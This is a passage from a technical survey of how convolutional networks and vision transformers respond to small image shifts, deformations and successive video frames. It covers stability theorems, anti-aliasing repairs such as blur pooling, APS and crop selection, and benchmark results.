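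Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, extended the theory to networks closer to those in use. For a description Φₙ built from n layers of filtering and averaging, they proved that

‖Φₙ(deformed x) − Φₙ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁ · (1 + n) · ‖∇τ‖ + (C₂/σₙ) · ‖τ‖) · ‖x‖

provided that ‖∇τ‖ is at most ½. Here σₙ is the width over which the last layer averages. The first term limits the effect of stretching and bending, and the second limits the effect of movement. For a pure shift only the second term remains, and it shrinks as the averaging becomes wider. The constant C₁ grows roughly with the cube of the filter width, measured relative to the averaging width of the layer before, which favours small filters and many layers. The condition on ‖∇τ‖ excludes rotations of more than about 29 degrees, so the most extreme angles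 in Engstrom and colleagues' grid lie just outside the theorem.

For a network with learned filters and ReLU functions, the right-hand side must also include the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, the kind of product that reached 793,000 for AlexNet. Bietti and Mairal point out that ordinary training does little to keep this product small, and they regard adversarial examples as a sign that it may be large. The theorem also assumes that every layer averages its output smoothly, over a width matched to the size of the next layer's filters, but many trained networks subsample without enough smoothing. The proof treats images as continuous and without borders, whereas a real shift moves some pixels out of the frame and others into it.

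Even for a network that met all these conditions, the theorem would not guarantee that a one-pixel shift leaves the prediction unchanged. For images, C₂ is about 5, and a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28. If the last layer averages over 32 pixels, the full width of the image, and the product of stretching factors is 1, the theorem's limit on the change in output is 5/32 × 28, or about 4.4. That is well above the margin of about 0.34 for the network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. The true change may be far smaller, since the theorem covers the worst possible image.

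The theory is more useful as a guide to design. Bietti and Mairal computed an untrained two-layer representation of handwritten digits and found that it changed almost in proportion to the size of the deformation. Combining coarser subsampling with wider averaging in the last layer reduced the additional change caused by shifts, while larger filters could make the representation less stable. These results agree with the theorem. Pooling has a less predictable effect in trained networks. Ruderman and colleagues reported in 2018 that stability to deformations can improve during training, especially in networks without pooling layers.

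### Stability relative to noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, asked whether trained networks become stable to smooth deformations and whether this makes them more accurate. They objected that earlier tests, including those of Azulay and Weiss, did not measure deformation alone, because they either produced images unlike the training set or cropped the image. They instead applied random smooth distortions that move points near the centre by about one pixel on average but keep the border fixed, so nothing enters or leaves the frame. Fixing the border also excludes plain shifts, so their results complement Azulay and Weiss's findings but cannot overturn them.

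They compared each deformation with random noise that changes the image by the same ℓ2 norm:

R = (typical squared change in output under deformation) / (typical squared change in output under noise)

An R of 1 means the network is as sensitive to a smooth deformation as to noise of equal size, and an R of 0.01 means the deformation causes a squared change a hundred times smaller. In ResNets and EfficientNets, a later family of convolutional networks, R was close to 1 before training, so the convolutional design alone did not make them more stable to deformations than to noise. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A fully connected network also started near 1, but its R rose during training. For a small LeNet, R fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested.

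Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithm of R and the logarithm of the test error (the share of test images misclassified) was 0.97. The test error was roughly 0.2 × √R, so an R of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6%, and an R of 0.01 to about 2%. Test error predicted R much better than depth or skip connections did. R began to fall only once the training set reached about a thousand images, and it kept falling as the training set grew.

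A network with a low R can still be sensitive to deformations. If training doubles the squared change under deformation and multiplies the squared change under noise by 20, R falls from 1 to 0.1, although the network has become less stable to both. Petrini and colleagues found that sensitivity to noise always increased with the size of the training set, while sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither measure alone predicted accuracy nearly as well as their ratio.

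Their explanation is that an accurate network must be sensitive to the differences that separate classes. Suppose only the first of two coordinates determines the class, and two training examples from different classes lie at (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, −5). They are about 10 apart, so a network that uses both coordinates can change its output gradually between them. A network that has learned to ignore the second coordinate must make the same change over a distance of 0.2, which requires a slope about 50 times as steep. It will classify new examples near the boundary better, but a little noise in the first coordinate will have a much larger effect. This account fits the measurements, but a correlation across architectures cannot show that lowering R would by itself make a network more accurate.

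## Why subsampling breaks shift invariance, and the repairs tried since 2019

Subsampling contributes to networks' sensitivity to one-pixel shifts, as do photographers' habits. Azulay and Weiss used a classic result from signal processing to show how subsampling destroys the shift invariance that convolution and pooling would otherwise provide. Several groups have since used the same result to try to restore that invariance.

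### When a sum survives subsampling

Suppose a filter responds only when a feature lies at its centre, so that one row of its feature map is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the image shifts one pixel to the left, the 1 moves from the fourth position to the third, and the sum over all positions is still 1. A stride of two keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The sum over those positions is 0 before the shift and 1 after, so later layers receive a different input although the feature is present in both images.

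Eero Simoncelli and colleagues warned in 1992 that subsampling breaks shift invariance. In a system that subsamples, shifting the input simply shifts the output only if the input shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so after five layers with a stride of two, the input shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels. InceptionResNetV2 has a total factor of 60. Azulay and Weiss therefore expect it to be exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 shifts, since both the horizontal and the vertical shift must be multiples of 60.

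The sum can still be invariant under a weaker condition. Let r(x) be the filter's response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. Suppose the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others by interpolation:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

Here B is a fixed function that spreads each kept value over its neighbours. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

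where K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every xᵢ. The left-hand side is the sum without subsampling, which a shift does not change. The sum of the kept values must therefore stay the same too, even though the individual values change.

According to the sampling theorem, this reconstruction is possible only if the feature map has no detail too fine for the sampling grid, which for a stride of two means no waves shorter than four positions. The lone 1 in the example breaks this rule because a sharp spike contains waves of every length. Blurring the map before subsampling removes the finest waves and spreads the spike over several positions, so some of it always falls on the grid.

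Blurring would be enough in a network made only of linear steps. Azulay and Weiss show with seven numbers why it can fail in a real one. They blur a spike with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, and then apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5:

| Step | Original | Shifted by one | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
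| After subsampling | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| After the threshold | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 and 6 |

The last row assumes a unit that passes on any value above 5 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU that first subtracts 5 would output 1 instead of 6, but the two sums would still differ. Both sums were 8 without the threshold, so the difference comes from the threshold, which lets one value of 6 through but blocks two values of 4. Azulay and Weiss found the same problem with an ideal filter that removes all the fine detail. Blurring alone therefore cannot guarantee that a network is invariant, because invariance also depends on the weights and thresholds the network has learned.

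### Less stability in deeper layers

If subsampling and non-linear functions cause the problem, it should grow with depth, because a deeper layer follows more of both. Azulay and Weiss tested this on three trained networks by attaching a new classifier to intermediate layers and training it on ImageNet. With classifiers attached to early layers, a one-pixel shift of an ordinary crop changed the prediction less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Classifiers attached to early layers probably also recognise fewer images correctly, which somewhat complicates the comparison.

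In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the responses were blurred, and their sum seemed to be preserved when the image shifted in the example that Azulay and Weiss examined. The two newer networks had sharper responses, which could appear when the image was in one position and vanish when it was in another. This difference is consistent with the Keras tests, where VGG16's predictions changed less often.

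Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured shift equivariance layer by layer in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that multiple.

The simplest remedy is not to subsample. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate, but only the network without subsampling was fully invariant to shifts, even for shrunken images in a black frame, which were not in its training data. Removing the stride is practical for images of 32 by 32 pixels but computationally demanding for larger ones. Zhang estimated that in the VGG network, computing every position would multiply the computation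 in the second to fifth groups of layers by 4, 16, 64 and 256 respectively.

### Blurring before subsampling

Early convolutional networks blurred before subsampling because they used average pooling. Designers later preferred max-pooling because it gave better accuracy. Zhang proposed splitting max-pooling into two steps with a blur between them, so the network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then subsamples.

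Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 over pairs with a stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one position, with the value that leaves one end re-entering at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the sum doubles from 2 to 4. This pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum of every adjacent pair, including overlapping ones, and then keeping every second result. Adding a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ between those two steps changes the outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. These still differ, but they are closer together and both add up to 3.

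Zhang applied the same change to convolutions with a stride and retrained nine networks on ImageNet. He measured consistency as how often a network assigned the same class to two randomly shifted crops of the same photograph. With a blur five positions wide, the consistency of ResNet50 rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, and that of ResNet18 from 85.1% to 88.3%. The gains across all nine networks ranged from 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. ResNet101, which has twice as many layers as ResNet50, reached only 89.8% without blurring.

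Accuracy rose in all nine networks even though blurring discards information. In ResNet50, for example, it rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. Zhang thinks the blur acts as regularisation. It also adds little computing time. In the VGG network for CIFAR-10, the widest filter tested added about 12% to the time needed to classify an image.

On CIFAR-10, the blur mattered most when training did not include shifted images. In that case, a filter seven positions wide raised the VGG network's consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When training included shifted images, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, while accuracy on shifted images fell slightly, from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang let the network learn the blur's weights, starting from the fixed five-position filter, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Ordinary training does not optimize separately for consistency, so the weights moved away from the filter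 that provided it.

Even after a gain of two points, almost 9% of the pairs of ImageNet crops still get different predictions. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own one-pixel shifts and called the blur "only a partial solution". The prediction still changed about 15% of the time for small photographs in a black frame, and the rate reached 20% for ordinary crops of the least typical photographs. Zhang had also left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unblurred because of the computation required at full resolution, so these networks do not show how much complete blurring would help. The threshold example suggests that it would still not be enough.

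### Choosing the sampling grid from the image

In 2021, Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić proposed a different repair, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). Subsampling with a stride of two can keep either the odd or the even positions along each dimension, which gives four possible grids in two dimensions. An ordinary network always keeps the same grid, but APS keeps the one whose values have the most total energy, measured for instance by the sum of their squares.

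This solves the threshold example if the row has an eighth value and wraps around at the ends. The blurred row 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 has the values 0, 4, 4, 0 at its odd positions, with an energy of 32, and 1, 6, 1, 0 at its even positions, with an energy of 38. APS keeps the second set. When the row shifts by one, those values move to the odd positions, and APS selects them again. The next layer receives 1, 6, 1, 0 in both cases, so a threshold gives the same result. A larger shift may move the selected values along the row, but later convolutions preserve that movement and global pooling removes it.

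With APS, predictions are exactly 100% consistent under whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around edges. This holds for any weights, so it requires no special training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with APS was 67.6% accurate, and a later version that learns how to choose the grid reached 69.1%.

The guarantee does not cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and camera movement rarely shifts an edge by exactly one pixel. A half-pixel shift produces new values between the old ones, which may appear on none of the four grids. APS also does not remove detail too fine for the grid it selects, so users often combine it with a blur.

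### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Researchers define shifts of any distance, including fractions of a pixel, by treating the pixels as samples of a smooth, continuous image. They reconstruct that image, move it, and sample it again. A network can be invariant to these shifts only if none of its layers creates detail too fine for the pixel grid.

The ReLU creates such detail even with a stride of one. It cuts off a wave at zero, leaving a sharp corner that contains arbitrarily fine waves. In 2023, Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry built a convolutional network that avoids this by using polynomials as its non-linear functions. Squaring a wave that repeats ten times across the image produces waves that repeat at most twenty times, so a grid twice as fine can hold the result without distortion. Their network moves each feature map to a finer grid, applies the polynomial, filters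 out the waves that the original grid cannot hold, and returns to the original grid. With wrap-around edges and this way of shifting, the network is invariant to shifts of any distance, including fractions of a pixel.

They started from ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design, and also had to change its normalisation layers. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella later proved that this change was necessary in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). ConvNeXt's layers divide the values at each position by their standard deviation at that position. The divisor therefore varies across the image, and multiplying two varying signals creates finer detail than either contains. Dividing the whole map by one number avoids this problem, and subtracting an average never causes it.

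Scanvic and colleagues confirmed the prediction on feature maps from a trained ResNet-18. They compared shifting a map before normalisation with shifting it afterwards, using a distance that is zero when the two results match. For fractional shifts, the distance was 0.0024 with ConvNeXt's normalisation and below 0.000001, about the size of rounding errors, with the alias-free replacement. Batch normalisation is fully equivariant to whole and fractional shifts, although it can greatly magnify small differences in the worst case.

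Vision transformers also have a stride, because they usually begin by cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. *Alias-Free ViT* replaces this step with several small-stride convolutions, with filtering before each subsampling. Its attention layers compare whole feature maps, whereas ordinary attention compares every patch with every other patch. Each comparison is a sum of products over all positions, which stays the same if both maps shift together.

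The table shows ImageNet results for a transformer with about 26 million weights, using images shifted with wrap-around edges. The worst-case column covers whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, and the training times are for the same eight graphics processors.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Accuracy under the worst shift | Training time |
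|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| With APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version loses almost no accuracy and is nearly as stable under half-pixel shifts as under whole-pixel ones. Its stability falls short of 100% because it keeps the usual non-linear function, GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), between the two changes of grid. Using polynomials instead would have made the stability exact but significantly reduced accuracy. Training takes seven times as long, mostly because the changes of grid rely on Fourier transforms, which current graphics processors handle inefficiently.

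### Two proposals from 2026

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) presents a method that removes the effect of position within each subsampling layer. The layer finds the largest value in a feature map, describes the map as a sum of wave patterns centred on that value, and builds a smaller map from the patterns. If the image shifts, the centre moves with it and the smaller map stays the same. The patterns fade towards the edges in a bell curve, which also blurs the map.

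Singh and colleagues compared this layer with earlier repairs in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary subsampling gave 90.9% consistency and 92.0% accuracy, Zhang's blur gave 98.1% and 94.3%, APS gave 100% and 94.5%, and the new layer gave 100% and 95.5%. This is limited evidence of an advantage over APS, because the new layer was no more accurate than APS in a ResNet-20 and the tests used only images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. The new layer and APS each took roughly ten times as long as max-pooling, and Singh and colleagues name the computation needed for large feature maps as their main limitation. They claim invariance to arbitrary shifts, but their proof covers only whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around edges.

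On CIFAR-10 images turned upside down, the networks with APS and those with the new layer both kept a consistency of 100%, but they classified fewer than half of the images correctly.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* proposes a much simpler change to VGG-16. One variant replaces the fully connected layers at the end with global average pooling and a single small layer, which reduces the trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,080. On 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, its average accuracy was 66.4%, against 64% for the original. The average loss of accuracy relative to a centred image fell from 0.09 to 0.06. Another variant, which pools after several layers, reduced the loss to 0.05 but was no more accurate than the original.

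This change handles large displacements but leaves the subsampling in place. The remaining effect is visible in a small experiment on MNIST. With pooling windows two pixels wide, accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels and dropped in between. With windows three and four pixels wide, the peaks were three and four pixels apart, respectively, as expected from the sampling argument.

### When the edges of the photograph change

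The exact guarantees all assume that images wrap around at the edges, but when a real camera turns slightly to the right, a column of pixels disappears on the left and a new one appears on the right. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) measured how such realistic shifts affect ordinary networks, models trained on very large image collections, and the alias-free ConvNeXt.

The researchers resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, took a 224 by 224 crop, moved the crop by one pixel, and recorded whether each model's predicted class changed. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop. They also used each model's internal description of the image, a list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers, to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and recorded whether a shift changed the match.

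OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of unlabeled images. In the table, "worst shift" means that at least one of the one-pixel shifts, including diagonal ones, changed the result. The last row gives results for a repair by Shifman and Weiss that selects a smaller crop before classification.

| Model | Accuracy | Class changed, random shift | Class changed, worst shift | Most similar picture changed, worst shift |
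|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images in leading models. That figure comes from the last column and is not the share of predictions that flip. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the predicted class of 6.6% of the images, and a random one changed 2.4%. For ResNet50, a random shift changed 5.5%, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version with ordinary crops.

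Whether the most similar picture stays the same is a demanding test, because several of the 1,300 pictures of the same kind of dog may be almost equally similar to the original. A tiny change in the description can then reorder them without much practical effect. Shifman and Weiss chose this test because other programs often use these descriptions for tasks besides classification. A network that predicts a stable class on ImageNet may still produce descriptions that are not stable enough for those tasks.

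More training data did not remove the problem. OpenCLIP's predicted class changed about as often as that of ResNet50, which learned from far fewer photographs. OpenCLIP's accuracy in the table was measured by comparison with similar labelled images, so it is not directly comparable with the others. DINOv2 was more stable, but so was ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet. Larger shifts changed more predictions. When Shifman and Weiss allowed shifts of up to nine pixels, the worst shift changed the predicted class of 15.8% of the images for DINOv2 and 34.8% for OpenCLIP.

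Removing aliasing helps with real camera movement, although it does not guarantee a stable prediction under these realistic shifts. The alias-free ConvNeXt was by far the most stable model without crop selection. Its accuracy was more than three points below that of ConvNeXt-T, the design it is based on. The size of this loss is uncertain, because a separate list that Shifman and Weiss copied from earlier papers gives the alias-free model an accuracy of 82.1%. The alias-free transformer of 2025 had higher accuracy under the worst realistic shift than its ordinary version, its APS version and three other vision transformers.

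### Selecting a crop before classification

Shifman and Weiss's own repair, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, leaves the network unchanged. It calculates a score for every possible 140 by 140 crop of the 224 by 224 image and sends only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the image moves by one pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels.

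The score does not have to identify the object. Scoring each crop by multiplying it by a fixed pattern of random numbers works almost as well as using a filter that detects large light or dark regions. The selection fails only if a shift pushes part of the highest-scoring crop out of the frame or brings in a new crop with a higher score.

This makes it possible to calculate a guarantee. There are n − k + 1 positions for a crop of width k in an image of width n, so 85 in each direction here. If the highest score is equally likely to occur anywhere, the share of images for which no shift of up to Δ pixels changes the selected crop is at least

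((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For a one-pixel shift, the lower bound on stability is (83/87)², or 91%. The true stability is higher because a network often gives the same answer for two different crops. With crop selection, DINOv2 predicted the same class under every one-pixel shift for 98.8% of the images, compared with 93.5% without it, but its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

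A larger crop keeps more of the photograph, which helps accuracy, but leaves fewer positions to choose from. If the method selected a 224 by 224 crop, the usual size for ImageNet networks, from a 256 by 256 image, the guarantee would fall to (31/35)², or 78% of images. The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger shifts, covering only 42% of images with 140-pixel crops and shifts of up to nine pixels. Like APS, the method handles only whole-pixel shifts.

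If crops can wrap around the edges, every shifted copy contains the same set of crops, so the selection never changes. DINOv2 is then 100% consistent, and its accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set is 83.9%, almost the same as without crop selection. Since 100% consistency under wrap-around shifts is no longer difficult to achieve, realistic shifts are the more informative test.

### Shift invariance and calculated perturbations

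Azulay and Weiss suspected that guaranteeing invariance for every pattern might reduce accuracy on datasets such as ImageNet, where an object's position and size carry information about its class. Later results give this suspicion little support, since blurring improved accuracy and the alias-free transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points.

Vasu Singla and colleagues argued in 2021 that shift invariance can lower worst-case stability under calculated pixel perturbations. Suppose one class contains a grey image with a single bright pixel, 1 above grey, and the other contains the same image with that pixel 1 below grey. A linear classifier that can use position can rely on this pixel alone, so a perturbation needs an ℓ2 norm of 1 to reach the decision boundary.

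A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give every pixel the same weight, so its output depends only on total brightness. In a 224 by 224 greyscale image, darkening each of the 50,176 pixels by 1/50,176 cancels the effect of a single pixel of brightness 1. The ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is 1/224, or about 0.0045. As in the linear account of adversarial examples, many tiny changes add up, and the classifier has to give weight even to pixels that carry no information.

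A non-linear classifier can be shift invariant without this weakness. For example, it could add the highest and lowest pixel values, measured from grey. The score would be 1 for the image with the bright pixel and −1 for the image with the dark one, wherever the pixel is. The smallest perturbation that brings the bright-pixel image's score to zero darkens that pixel and one other by 0.5 each. Its ℓ2 norm is about 0.71, regardless of image size. However, training may not find such a classifier.

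In Zhang's measurements, blurring slightly improved the average-case stability of a trained ResNet50. The network changed its prediction between images with different Gaussian noise 12.4% of the time with blurring, compared with 14.0% without blurring. Zhang left resistance to adversarial examples for later work.

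## Successive video frames and gradual image changes, 2019 to 2026

Successive video frames test a network on small changes that occur in real footage, whereas its failures on artificial edits, such as shifted crops or added noise, may not show much about its behaviour in use. At 30 frames per second, two neighbouring frames usually look identical to a person, so a network that labels one "fox" and the next "sheep" has failed.

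Researchers who test networks on successive video frames do not control what changes between them. The object may turn, the camera may move, the light may flicker, and fast motion may blur one frame more than the other. Compression also adds differences, because video files store some frames whole and reconstruct the others from their neighbours. A test on video can therefore measure how often predictions change, but not which of these causes is responsible. Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues and by Azulay and Weiss had shown examples from a handful of videos, and in 2019 two groups measured the effect on thousands.

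### Accuracy a fraction of a second later

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 video segments, each showing an everyday object for 15 to 20 seconds. They chose 56,209 "anchor frames" from separate shots and took the five frames before and after each one at 15 frames per second. They trained twelve architectures, including VGG, ResNet, Inception and MobileNet, to classify the anchor frames into 23 classes, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Without training on video frames, ImageNet networks were on average 27% less accurate on them, so the effect of unfamiliar images would have been hard to separate from unstable predictions.

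Their measure, conditional accuracy, is the share of correctly classified anchor frames for which the network also correctly classifies a neighbour at a given distance. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) puts the resulting loss at about 3% for the best networks on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. More accurate networks lost less.

Gu and colleagues also applied ten artificial edits to the anchor frames. Across their 24 trained networks, stability across video frames had a correlation of 0.97 with stability under small shifts, 0.96 with stability under saturation changes and 0.95 with stability under hue changes. The correlation was 0.65 for Gaussian noise and −0.1 for coarser pixels. Small shifts and colour changes may therefore substitute for video when none is available. However, accuracy could explain part of these correlations, since the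 more accurate networks were more stable under shifts, colour changes and video.

Neighbouring video frames are far apart in the norms used for adversarial examples. Across 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the ℓ∞ norm of the difference averaged 213 on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas adversarial perturbations usually stay within 16. A single sharp edge moving by one pixel can produce a difference that large. Fewer than 0.01% of the pairs on which a network failed differed by at most 16, so robust accuracy at that size leaves out almost all of these failures.

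Gu and colleagues tried weight decay, label smoothing and several penalties on the class scores, with 25 settings for each, but none of these methods helped all twelve architectures. One of the penalties, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar scores to an image and an adversarially perturbed copy. It improved MobileNet by 0.8%. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, improved ResNet-152 by 1.2%. The largest gain they name was 1.3%, for VGG19.

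### Frames reviewed by people

A loss of 3% is small enough that bad labels or sudden movements might explain it, and nobody had checked the frames in Gu and colleagues' test by eye. Shankar and colleagues checked frames by eye for two collections, ImageNet-Vid and part of YouTube-BoundingBoxes. They took one anchor frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained annotators compared every neighbour with its anchor and marked the pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a clear change of background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time because people tend to overlook large changes when they watch a sequence. They reviewed the doubtful pairs again together, and a pair stayed in the dataset only if a strict majority called it similar.

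The annotators accepted 81% of the pairs, which left 3,139 anchor frames, each typically with 20 similar neighbours. They added missing labels to 41% of the accepted YouTube anchors, which supports the suspicion about the labels.

Shankar and colleagues then applied a much stricter rule than Gu and colleagues had. They counted an anchor as correct only if the network classified every similar frame correctly, so one error in about twenty frames made the whole anchor count as wrong. The table shows the effect on some of their networks.

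| Network | ImageNet-Vid, anchor frame | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | YouTube, anchor frame | YouTube, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8% | 53.2% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
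| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |

Shankar and colleagues give the median drop in accuracy as 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on the YouTube frames. The YouTube figure looks low, since most networks in their full results lost between 13 and 18 points on those frames. Training on video frames made ResNet-50 much more accurate on both sets, but its drop on ImageNet-Vid stayed at 15 points. With adversarial training, the drop was about three points smaller than for networks of similar accuracy.

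Visible differences between frames explain little of the loss. ResNet-152 lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-Vid before the review and 14.4 after it. Compression seems to matter somewhat more. Video formats store "I-frames" whole, build "P-frames" from earlier frames, and build "B-frames" from earlier and later ones. The loss was 14.4 points when I-frames were removed from the test, 12.2 without B-frames, and 10.2 without P-frames. These figures do not show that compression caused the difference, because removing frames also gives a network fewer chances to fail, and only 415 anchors remained in the test without P-frames.

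Small changes between video frames also caused errors in object detectors, which label each object and draw a box around it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. Shankar and colleagues replaced each anchor frame in ImageNet-Vid with the nearby frame on which the detector did worst. The mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 62.8 to 48.8 when it was built on ResNet-50. When only the position of the box counted, the score still fell from 76.6 to 64.2, so the detector was misplacing or missing boxes as well as mislabelling objects.

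### Two verdicts on the same predictions

Much of the difference between 3% and 15 points comes from the scoring rule. Suppose two networks each correctly classify ten anchor frames, one from each of ten videos, and each anchor has ten neighbours, one at each distance from one to ten frames. Network A gets every neighbour in the first video wrong and all the others right. Network B gets one neighbour wrong in each video, at distance one in the first video, distance two in the second, and so on.

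| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbours | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct at each distance (Gu and colleagues) | 90% | 90% |
| Videos without any error (Shankar and colleagues) | 90% | 0% |

The better rule depends on the use. If a single wrong frame can set off an alarm or an emergency stop, network B is much worse than network A. If a program takes a majority vote over the ten neighbouring frames, network B classifies every video correctly, while network A still misclassifies one.

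The two sets of measurements also suggest that errors cluster, with many bad frames in some videos and none in most. If each of 20 neighbours had an independent 3% chance of failing, at least one would fail for 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, of the anchors. The best network's accuracy fell by only 8.2 points on the YouTube frames. Shankar and colleagues found further evidence of clustering when they tested all the networks on the one frame from each video that most networks misclassified. Accuracy fell less than it did on each network's own worst frame, but still substantially, so the networks partly fail on the same frames.

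If a test counts an image as failed when any one edit changes the model's answer, the failure rate will rise as more edits are added. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, with a range of artificial edits that leave the right answer unchanged. Overlaid text was the most disruptive type and changed the model's answer at least once for 23.9% of the images. When all types of edit were counted together, the answer changed at least once for 37.6% of the images.

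### Gradual changes made by software

Artificial sequences are less realistic than video, but they give researchers control over what changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, which turns each ImageNet validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one, the photograph slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others, it gradually rotates, tilts, changes size, brightens, blurs or disappears behind snow. Two further types add faint random noise.

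For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

(number of times the predicted class changes from one frame to the next) / (m · (n − 1)).

In noise sequences each frame has its own noise, so its prediction is compared with that for the clean first frame instead of the previous frame. Because some types of change are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's flip probability for each type by AlexNet's. The result is the flip rate, and its average over the ten types is the mean flip rate, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition. The mean flip rate was 66.9% for VGG-19, 72.8% for ResNet-18 and 58.0% for ResNet-50. The figures below are flip probabilities, calculated by multiplying the flip rates by AlexNet's flip probabilities.

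| Change per step | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide by one pixel | 11.0% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| Change of size | 23.5% | 11.5% | 11.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 17.7% | 14.0% |

ResNet-50's predicted class changed in 4.8% of the slide's one-pixel steps, which is close to the rates for one-pixel shifts of ordinary crops. At that rate, the class changes about one and a half times on average over a slide of 30 pixels.

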